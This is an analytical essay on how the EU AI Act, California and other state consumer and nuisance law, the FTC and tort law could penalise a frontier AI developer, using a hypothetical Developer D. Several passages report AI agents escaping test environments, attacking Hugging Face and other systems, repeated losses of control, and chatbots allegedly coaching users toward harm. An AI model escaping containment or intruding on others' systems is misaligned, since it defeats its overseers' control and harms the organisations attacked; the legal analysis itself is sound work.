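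No enforcer under the three state frontier laws can do this, and supporters of the European approach could reasonably treat it as their best evidence. But the power has two possible weaknesses. First, the Commission wrote it into its own procedural rules, and the provisions authorizing those rules refer to arrangements for evaluations and to "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings about fines. A developer facing an order could argue that a power to keep a product off the market goes beyond procedure. Second, Article 101 does not expressly list disobeying an interim measure among the acts for which the Commission can fine a developer. The Commission would have to argue that the developer had also infringed the AI Act itself, which was already the basis of the order.

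### What the Commission can fine, and how a developer can defend itself

Under the European Commission's text of Article 101, a developer can be fined for four things: infringing the relevant provisions of the act; failing to comply with a request for documents or information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly; failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93; and refusing access to a model for an evaluation. The last three concern obstruction, so a developer that cooperates fully can be fined only for the first, the one that requires the Commission to prove a breach of a vaguely worded duty.

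The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* interprets turnover as the whole group's, so a developer could not reduce the fine by putting the model in a small subsidiary. The 7% maximum that news reports often mention, including The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, applies to other parts of the act, such as the ban on certain uses of AI.

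The Commission must also find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. California's penalty clause has no such condition for a developer that breaks its own framework. Negligence is not very hard to show when a company has its own safety researchers, but the requirement protects a developer that tested carefully and missed a danger nobody could reasonably have found. When setting the fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

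Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can see the documents the findings rely on. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, under confidentiality terms. Developers also have the procedural rights that EU product-surveillance law gives manufacturers.

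A developer can appeal a fine to the Court of Justice, which can raise the fine as well as cut it.

Delay gives the developer only limited protection from a fine. The Commission has five years to impose one. If the conduct is continuing, that period starts on the day it ends, so it would not begin while a company kept a dangerous model on sale. Each investigative step, even an information request, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

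### Which models the Commission can act on now

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This transition period applies to each model separately, so a company can be fined over a frontier model released in late 2026 while its older models are still in transition.

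### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that it had asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, which cannot be right for the first requests if Euractiv had already reported them.

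The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients at the time.

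It is unclear how much pressure these letters carried. According to Mätzler, the AI Office headed them "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that companies are legally required to answer, but that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering. Article 101 does not require a second request, so sending one appears to be a courtesy.

In October, Virkkunen revealed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected,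 and how the companies had changed their practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Uuk mentions no fine, withdrawal or binding commitment in the account of 24 November. Three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, were still urging EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. A regulator must wait for a company's answers, test its model and hear its defence, so the lack of a fine after four months is weak evidence that the powers don't work. But no developer has yet had to decide whether to obey a request to withdraw a model.

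In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares says the act required a report, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If lawyers cannot agree on which incidents a company must report, the Commission will find it hard to prove that a company negligently failed to report one.

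### How well the powers would work against a release

The most basic limit is that a developer does not need permission to release a model in the EU. It must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which can give officials some warning. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen has said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This was her opinion, and to enforce it in a particular case, the Commission would have to show that the release infringed Article 55 or use its untested power to order interim measures.

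A vague duty to "assess and mitigate" risks lets a regulator act on a danger that no legislator imagined, which a fixed list of required safeguards would not. But the developer will usually know far more about its model than the regulator does, and can present expert evidence that its mitigation was reasonable. Companies that signed the Code have less room to dispute what the duty requires. Meta did not sign it, so the Commission would have to do more itself to show that Meta's mitigation was inadequate.

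The AI Office had about 125 staff for all its tasks in October 2026. At the end of July, the Commission had announced 38 additional staff to monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Benifei considers these numbers nowhere near enough, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, agrees that the office needs far more technical expertise. The groups behind the open letter say the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check. Article 92 already gives the Commission the legal right to do so, so the groups are mostly asking for money and engineers.

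The Commission cannot withdraw a model that its developer keeps out of the EU. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export-control orders, and an EU official admitted to AFP that this could happen again. The law has succeeded in one sense if Europeans are not using a model, but a criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a European hospital. A developer that doubts its model would pass a European evaluation can also sell it in other countries first. If the Commission withdrew an open-weight model, copies that people had already downloaded would stay in Europe.

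Pandit worries that a developer can announce that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and now uses another one. Withdrawal applies to a particular model, and frontier developers replace theirs every few months, so a slow investigation might end with a request to withdraw a model the company had already stopped selling. The fine would still be available because it punishes past conduct, which is one reason the European case needs both sanctions.

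Finally, most of the developers are American, and the Trump administration objects to European fines on American companies. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American firms, according to Soares. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI argued in July that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably influence how the Act is enforced for years. Four of those months had passed by the end of November.

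### Developer D under the EU AI Act

D sells access to its model in the EU, so it has placed the model on the market. As a frontier model, it is well above the EU's computing threshold, so the law presumes it belongs in the systemic-risk class. Assume that D released the model in October 2026, after the enforcement powers began.

The Commission would have to argue that, by leaving out the biological-weapons filter, D failed to mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55(1)(b). Breaching D's own framework is not in itself an infringement, but the framework is very useful evidence. D had written in it that this model should not be on sale without the filter, so D could hardly claim not to have foreseen the danger, and the Commission could easily show at least negligence. D's best defence is probably that other safeguards, such as checks on who opens an account, reduced the risk enough. Article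 55 does not mention filters, and D could argue that its framework was stricter than the law.

Suppose an employee uses the whistleblower tool, and the Commission asks D under Article 91 whether the filter is running. An honest answer would more or less prove that the safeguard is missing. The Commission can fine D separately for answering falsely or not answering. It can then evaluate the model, with D's logging switched off, by asking for the kind of help that the filter should block. If the model gives that help, the Commission has the serious and substantiated concern it needs to request that D add the filter.

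D would probably agree at this point. If it offered a commitment in a structured dialogue, the Commission could make that commitment binding and close the matter, and D might pay nothing. If D refused, the Commission could request that it withdraw the model, and could fine it both for the original infringement and for ignoring the request. 3% of D's turnover is about $600 million. If the evidence looked bad enough from the start, the Commission could skip these steps and try to order D to stop offering the model during the investigation.

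Withdrawal would cover only the EU market. D could keep selling the unfiltered model in California and New York until an American court ordered it to stop.

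## The case that governments can already act under consumer protection and nuisance law

An American court could order Developer D to stop under laws older than any AI statute. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General ask for an injunction against any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Nuisance provisions from 1872 let public officials ask a court to end a danger to the community. Other states have similar laws. If these laws are enough, governments could already punish a reckless developer before SB 53 and similar statutes added some useful duties.

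Many state officials hold this view, and they have an obvious interest in it. In November 2025 Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general in writing to Congress to argue that states must be free to use existing laws against the risks of AI as well as to write new ones (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). He made the same argument in court a year later.

### California's suit against OpenAI

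After escaping from their test in July 2026, OpenAI's experimental models spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its models only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit parent, its business arm and up to 100 others whom the state may name later, in San Francisco Superior Court. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state rejects the science-fiction account in which a machine ran amok and nobody could have known. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks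 and did not follow its own internal policies.

The state also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law. The state has to prove that a practice was fraudulent, unfair or unlawful.

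A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. An attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a statement or lost money, or that the company meant to mislead. California says OpenAI assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, when its safeguards could not contain the models. OpenAI could answer that its statements were accurate when it made them, or that a word like "robust" is too vague to be false.

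Unfairness is harder to define. California courts have used several tests, and a common one weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. A judge who applied that test here would have to decide fairly directly how safe AI testing ought to be.

As the California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech* (1999), a business practice that breaks another law is also "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law, which supplies its own remedies. This could make a large difference to SB 53, which enforces its duties only through monetary penalties. An attorney general who sued under the Unfair Competition Law over a breach of SB 53 could also ask for an injunction.

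It is not established whether California has borrowed SB 53 in its case against OpenAI. The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns nuisance. Its first nine paragraphs do not name SB 53, and neither do the accounts by the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But lawyers usually list borrowed statutes near the end of a complaint, under the claim itself, so these omissions are weak evidence. The allegation about internal policies resembles SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework, but it would fit an ordinary deception claim equally well.

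The second claim is public nuisance. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly enough to cover anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing it. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society.

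Judges disagree about how far nuisance law reaches beyond smoke, noise and sewage. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was poisonous. Four years later, the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, declining to extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. California's case against OpenAI is more traditional than either because OpenAI ran the tests itself, much as a factory owner runs the plant whose waste leaks into a river. A case about a model's release would be closer to the paint and opioid cases, since the harm would usually come through someone else's use of the product.

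### What California wants, and what OpenAI answers

The injunction is probably the most important remedy California has asked for. The state also wants restitution of money or property, disgorgement, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, OpenAI's parent and business arm would together owe $400,000. If it counted misleading statements separately for every customer who saw them, the total could run to billions. A California appeals court accepted a high count in 2022, when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted deceptive communications one by one and charged $1,250 for each.

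OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out the company for an industry-wide problem. He also pointed to its actions since July, which include publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri denies this. He said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state replies that in June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

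No court has ruled on any of this. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could have two benefits. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and add other safeguards, and the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could prevent both the ruling and much of the disclosure.

The suit is mostly about testing, so even a complete victory for California would only partly clarify how the law applies to releases. The state says that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. The state's reasoning would still apply fairly well to a company that left a safeguard out of a released model. Such a company would also have known of the danger and told the public it was under control, and it would have exposed many more people to it.

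Other states acted earlier on the same incident. Fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI in August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), demanding that it halt the tests until it could run them safely, according to MLex (2026). Alabama then issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. The letter has no legal force, but it suggests that attorneys general read consumer law broadly, since the victim of the hack was another AI company.

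### Suits and demands over released products

Governments have also acted against products that anyone can use. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

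Florida's case is much closer to the subject of a dangerous release than California's. The Florida Attorney General's Office asks the court to stop the alleged practices within the state and to end what it calls "a dangerous public nuisance". It also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine on the company, so a judgment against Altman himself might worry other executives more. PPC Land counts ten claims, including negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, which suggests that Florida's lawyers are not sure which will succeed.

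By mid-November 2026 at least eight US states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, the Associated Press reports. The states say the chatbot harms children and deceives adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI answered in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The government of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school. It alleges that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

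California's most direct action against a released model began with a cease and desist letter. Attorney General Bonta sent it to xAI in January 2026, when the company's model Grok was producing sexualized images of real women and children on a large scale. He demanded that xAI stop this at once and describe its corrective steps within five days. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) lists the laws he relied on: a Civil Code section on sexually explicit material, several Penal Code provisions and the Unfair Competition Law.

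Only a court could have ordered xAI to comply, so the state would have had to sue if xAI had ignored the letter. Still, the episode shows that an attorney general can respond within days to a specific feature of a specific model. xAI had advertised a "spicy mode", and the attorney general's office treated that mode as a cause of the abuse in its announcement.

In all these cases, the states can point to injured users or to images that are illegal in themselves. A case about catastrophic risk may lack comparable evidence, because a model that could help somebody build a weapon causes no such harm until somebody tries to use it for that purpose.

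### OpenAI's agreement with California

The restructuring memorandum of October 2025 gives California an extra tool that applies only to OpenAI. The memorandum lets a safety committee of the company's nonprofit parent halt a release.

If the business arm ignored a veto, the Attorney General could ask the San Francisco Superior Court to order the company to obey it. This would be far easier to prove than nuisance, because the state would only have to show that the company had gone ahead despite the committee's veto, not that the model was dangerous. The Attorney General also supervises charities in California, which gives him a second source of authority over the nonprofit parent.

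The weakness is that the committee belongs to OpenAI, and its members can't veto a model over a danger they never hear about. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, citing evidence from the trial between Elon Musk and Altman. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes that evidence as pointing to potential governance failures at the company.

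Bonta has not yet visibly enforced the memorandum, and the title page of his November complaint lists no claim for breach of it. One plausible reason is that the memorandum's most useful power concerns releases, whereas the Hugging Face attack resulted from a test.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general federal consumer law, forbids unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the Commission can act before anyone gets hurt.

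Section 5 also reaches companies that supply others with the means to deceive. The advocacy group EPIC relied on this in October 2024, when it asked the Commission to investigate OpenAI. *In re OpenAI* (2024) argues that OpenAI breaks the law both directly and through the businesses that build on its API and its store of customised chatbots. EPIC asked for an injunction and remedies including deletion. Deletion is a real possibility, since in 2021 the Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. But anyone can file such a request, and the Commission need not act on it.

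The Commission has limited power to fine companies or recover money for consumers. It generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5. It must first obtain an order against the company, and can seek penalties only if the company then violates that order. The main exceptions are for conduct that breaks a specific rule, or that the company knew the Commission had already condemned in an earlier case. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also stopped the Commission from using its usual route through the federal courts to recover money for consumers.

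A first order can still lead to large fines later. Facebook settled privacy charges with the Commission in 2012 without paying a fine, and in 2019 paid $5 billion for violating that settlement. An AI developer would likewise pay no fine for its first breach, but could face large fines for further breaches for up to 20 years afterward. Frontier companies release new models every few months, so the first breach might be the one that causes serious harm.

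The Commission is investigating the AI industry as a whole. Myrow says the Commission opened the inquiry after the Hugging Face hack, although Axios reported that the inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed the hack (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, 2026). Such inquiries can take years, and this one had produced no public charge against a developer by mid-November.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

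If a person had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have had an obvious law to use. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, and California's Penal Code punishes knowingly accessing a computer system without permission.

The difficulty is the word "intentionally". By all public accounts, nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. A company's criminal intent normally comes from its employees, and the law does not treat a model as an employee or as a person with intentions of its own. Carelessness is not enough, because the part of the federal act that punishes recklessly causing damage applies only to people who accessed the computer intentionally.

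The 80 losses of control give a prosecutor only a weak way around this. The prosecutor would have to argue that, after so many escapes, a company that starts another test knows its agents will break into something. But knowing that an accident may well happen again is recklessness rather than knowledge, and most of the 80 cases may not have involved anyone else's computer. The prosecutor would also have to persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt.

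When a customer tells a released model to attack a hospital, the customer clearly intends the intrusion. To convict the developer of helping, a prosecutor would normally need to show that the company also meant the crime to succeed. Selling a tool that criminals may misuse is far from enough to prove that intent.

Civil law may avoid some of the difficulties of a criminal prosecution. California alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other people's systems without authorization, and it could sue under the Unfair Competition Law for a violation of a computer-crime statute. The state would then face the lower civil burden of proof, but it would still have to show whatever mental state the computer-crime statute requires. A public nuisance claim avoids the problem of proving intent. Public nuisance can also be a misdemeanour in California, but the ordinary maximum fine for a misdemeanour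 is $1,000.

### Whether courts would be making up the safety rules afterwards

A developer can't look up how isolated a test environment has to be, or how good a biological-weapons filter must be before the company may sell a model, the way a driver can look up the speed limit. If penalties come from general law, a judge in 2028 may decide that engineers acted unreasonably in 2026, already knowing how things turned out, and a judge in Florida might reach the opposite conclusion. Attorneys general are mostly elected politicians who choose their own targets, so Pusateri's complaint about singling out has some force.

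This objection has very little weight against a claim of deception, because a company knows whether it has installed the safeguard it describes to customers and does not need a regulation to know that it should not lie about it.

The lack of a specific standard is a more serious problem for unfairness and nuisance claims, but courts have long applied general standards to new technology, and they don't let an industry set its own. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although the industry had not generally adopted them. OpenAI's argument that the entire industry has a problem is therefore not a complete defence. California has also built much of its case on OpenAI's own material, so the company can hardly claim that the standard surprised it. The state says OpenAI warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade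 and then broke its own policies.

But if a developer's candid warnings and strict internal policies become the best evidence against it, its lawyers will advise it to write fewer of them.

Judges may also be poorly suited to overseeing an injunction against OpenAI. The order would tell the company what the court expected of it in future, but the judge would have to supervise the engineering of one of the most complicated products in the world, while competitors could carry on as before. California courts can decline to grant an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law when it would draw them into complex economic policy, and OpenAI may well ask the court to do so here.

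A release would make it even harder for a judge to balance harm against usefulness. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that spreading powerful AI widely makes society safer because more people can help to build defences, according to the Los Angeles Times. The judge would have to decide how much weight to give that claim. The two men also compare AI safeguards to seat belt and traffic laws. That comparison is awkward for anyone who thinks general law is enough, because legislators and regulators wrote those rules in advance.

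Consumer protection and nuisance law give governments a credible way to act against a developer that misleads people, and a decent way to act against one that ignores a danger it has already seen. They are poorly suited to deciding how much risk a new kind of model may carry when its developer has been honest about that risk.

### Developer D under general law

D has hurt nobody, but a deception claim doesn't require harm. D still states in its published framework that it will not release this model without a biological-weapons filter. From the day of the release, that statement is false and likely to mislead the public, even if D never mentions the filter in its advertising. D might argue that hardly any customers read safety frameworks, but this would probably do more to reduce the number of violations than to defeat the claim. The maximum penalty would be $2,500 for a single violation,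 or $250 million if there were one violation for each of 100,000 Californian customers.

Under the borrowing rule, the state could also argue that the release was an unlawful business practice because D broke SB 53 when it ignored its own framework. D could object that the legislature meant SB 53's money penalty to be the only remedy for this breach. The objection looks weak, because SB 53's duties expressly add to those under other laws. If the state won, a judge could order D to install the filter or stop selling the model, which SB 53's own penalty clause does not allow. The judge could also make D give up its profits from the unfiltered version.

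The state could also act before the release. In an unrelated complaint against the carmaker Hyundai, the California Attorney General's Office notes that it can sue anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. The Attorney General could therefore ask for an injunction to stop the release if an employee told him a month before the launch that D planned to leave out the filter. He would need good evidence of the plan and a judge willing to act quickly.

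New York's Attorney General has a comparable power under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, and can seek an injunction against repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. Conduct that affects more than one person counts as repeated. The Federal Trade Commission could also bring a deception case, but it would probably obtain only an order and could seek a fine only for a later violation. Computer-crime law does not apply, because no one has broken into a computer system.

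A nuisance claim against D would be difficult. California could argue that D has put a large part of the public at risk of a biological attack. D would answer that no attack has happened, that an attack would require a criminal who also obtained materials and skills, and that its other safeguards would probably catch such a person. The state would have only test results and expert opinion about a disaster that may never occur, whereas in the OpenAI case it can at least point to real intrusions.

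If D had first removed the filter requirement from its framework and told customers plainly that the model had no filter, the claims of deception and unlawfulness would largely disappear. California would be left with claims of unfairness and nuisance, and no court appears to have used either to stop the release of an AI model.

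## The case that injured people can make developers pay

If somebody used Developer D's unfiltered model in a biological attack, the survivors could sue D themselves without waiting for an attorney general or the European Commission to act. A court bases damages on what the claimants lost, so neither SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation nor the EU's cap of 3% of turnover would limit them. An American jury can also award punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim.

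The argument for private lawsuits is that developers fear them more than any fine. Some indirect evidence for this comes from FIRE, a free-speech group that opposes broad liability for what chatbots tell people. Its *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* suggests that civil suits may end up restricting users more than anything else, because developers will limit what their models say to stay out of court. It cites a tracker of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

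The lack of a ceiling also matters to claimants. Families of people killed or hurt in the Tumbler Ridge shooting live in British Columbia but sued OpenAI in California. Their lawyers explained in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) that Canadian law caps pain-and-suffering damages at about C$470,000, and that the relatives of a wrongfully killed child in British Columbia usually recover nothing.

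### Negligence and product liability, step by step

In a negligence case the claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and harm.

A duty is a legal obligation to take care. The California Senate's *AB 316* (2025) summarises the state's broad starting rule that everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Courts are much more reluctant to make a company protect one stranger from another, unless the company has a special relationship with one of them or helped create the danger.

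A developer breaches its duty if it does less than a reasonable developer would have done. The claimant must also show that this failure was a substantial factor in the injury, and that the injury was a reasonably foreseeable result. There must be actual harm, usually to a person or property.

Product liability depends on the product rather than the company's conduct, so even a very careful manufacturer may still have to pay if a defect injures someone. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This would greatly help someone injured by an AI model, because the developer holds most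 of the evidence about how the model works.

But it isn't settled whether a model is a product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a changing online service, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should extend product liability to social media features, but acknowledges that the doctrine has covered tangible products and not services. If judges agree with OpenAI, claimants can still sue for negligence, which also applies to services.

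### What a broken safety rule adds

Breach is often the hardest step, because the two sides can argue for years about what a reasonable developer would have done. A broken statute can shorten the argument. Under the California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 669*, a court presumes that the defendant was careless if four conditions hold:

- the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation;
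- the violation caused the death or injury;
- the injury came from the kind of event that the rule was designed to prevent;
- the injured person belonged to the class of people whom the rule was meant to protect.

Lawyers call this negligence per se. CACI, the state's standard civil jury instructions, quotes a court as explaining that the claimant "borrows" the statute to prove duty and the standard of care but still has to prove causation. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it acted as a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have.

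A sympathetic claim can fail on the fourth condition. In *Ramirez v. Nelson* (2008), a worker died while trimming a tree near a power line, and his parents relied on a safety law about such lines. The California Supreme Court denied them the presumption because the worker himself had broken that law and so was outside the class it protected.

SB 53 gives the public no right to sue over a breach, but that doesn't rule out the presumption, because the claimant would be suing for negligence and using SB 53 only to prove part of the claim. Claimants already use criminal statutes this way. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four suits against OpenAI that rely on California's crime of deliberately aiding a suicide, one of which also relies on the crime of manslaughter.

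A judge might still hesitate to apply the presumption to SB 53, because it would turn a framework that the developer wrote itself into the legal standard of care. If an attack killed three people, far fewer than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires, the developer would also argue that the third condition is not met because the legislature meant to prevent larger events. I think the claimant has the better argument, because section 669 refers to the nature of the event and not to its size. No court appears to have decided either point.

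Without the presumption, the framework would still be useful evidence. The California Supreme Court accepted in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) that an employer's own safety rules can help a jury decide what due care required. A framework also shows that the developer knew about the danger and considered a particular safeguard feasible. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died after ChatGPT allegedly coached her off her medication, and her parents make a similar argument from OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, those rules firmly forbid the model to reproduce copyrighted text but treat medical advice less strictly. The parents infer that OpenAI knew how to build the limit on medical advice that their daughter needed.

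A knowing breach could also expose the developer to punitive damages. California allows them when there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. Testimony from an executive who approved a release after reading that the framework forbade it would badly damage the company's defense.

### AB 316 and the model that acted alone

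California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition narrow. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can argue that others share the fault. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July hack, OpenAI could not argue that its agents had acted on their own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the escape. AB 316 therefore matters most for agents, because when a criminal asks a released model for help, the developer will want to blame the criminal, which the law still allows.

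### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines software as a product, and it covers AI systems whether customers download them or use them online. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and would have to rely mainly on the older national rules.

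A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Article 10 makes a defect easier to prove, in a way that resembles section 669. A court must presume a defect if the product does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. It must also presume one if the developer disobeys an order to disclose relevant evidence. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

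It is unclear whether the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks counts as a mandatory safety requirement for this purpose. The duty is mandatory and concerns safety, but it does not require a model to have any particular feature. A developer might also argue that a recipe for a pathogen is information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. The claimant would reply that the defect is in the software that provides the recipe.

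The directive clearly favours claimants on two points. When a defect and a third party both contribute to the damage, the third party's role does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim. Member states also can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products. The 1985 directive allowed such caps if they were set at €70 million or more.

However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work. A hospital patient injured during a cyberattack could claim, but the hospital could not.

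The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption probably covers a university that uploads a small model for other researchers, but probably not a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services. Some open-weight models also have licences too restrictive to count as open source. If a business builds exempt software into its own product, the injured person can sue that business.

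### What the courts have decided so far

The largest group of private claims over one event concerns the Tumbler Ridge shooting of 10 February 2026, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content but had not told the police, and the shooter opened a second account. Infobae counted 41 suits by November, from relatives, survivors, the school district and the provincial government. The claimants say two OpenAI employees found the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for a referral, and OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer denying that public relations played any part.

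OpenAI disputes almost all parts of the claims. It argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty under California law to protect people whom a patient threatens. It disputes the product defect claims by saying that ChatGPT is a service. It also says that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

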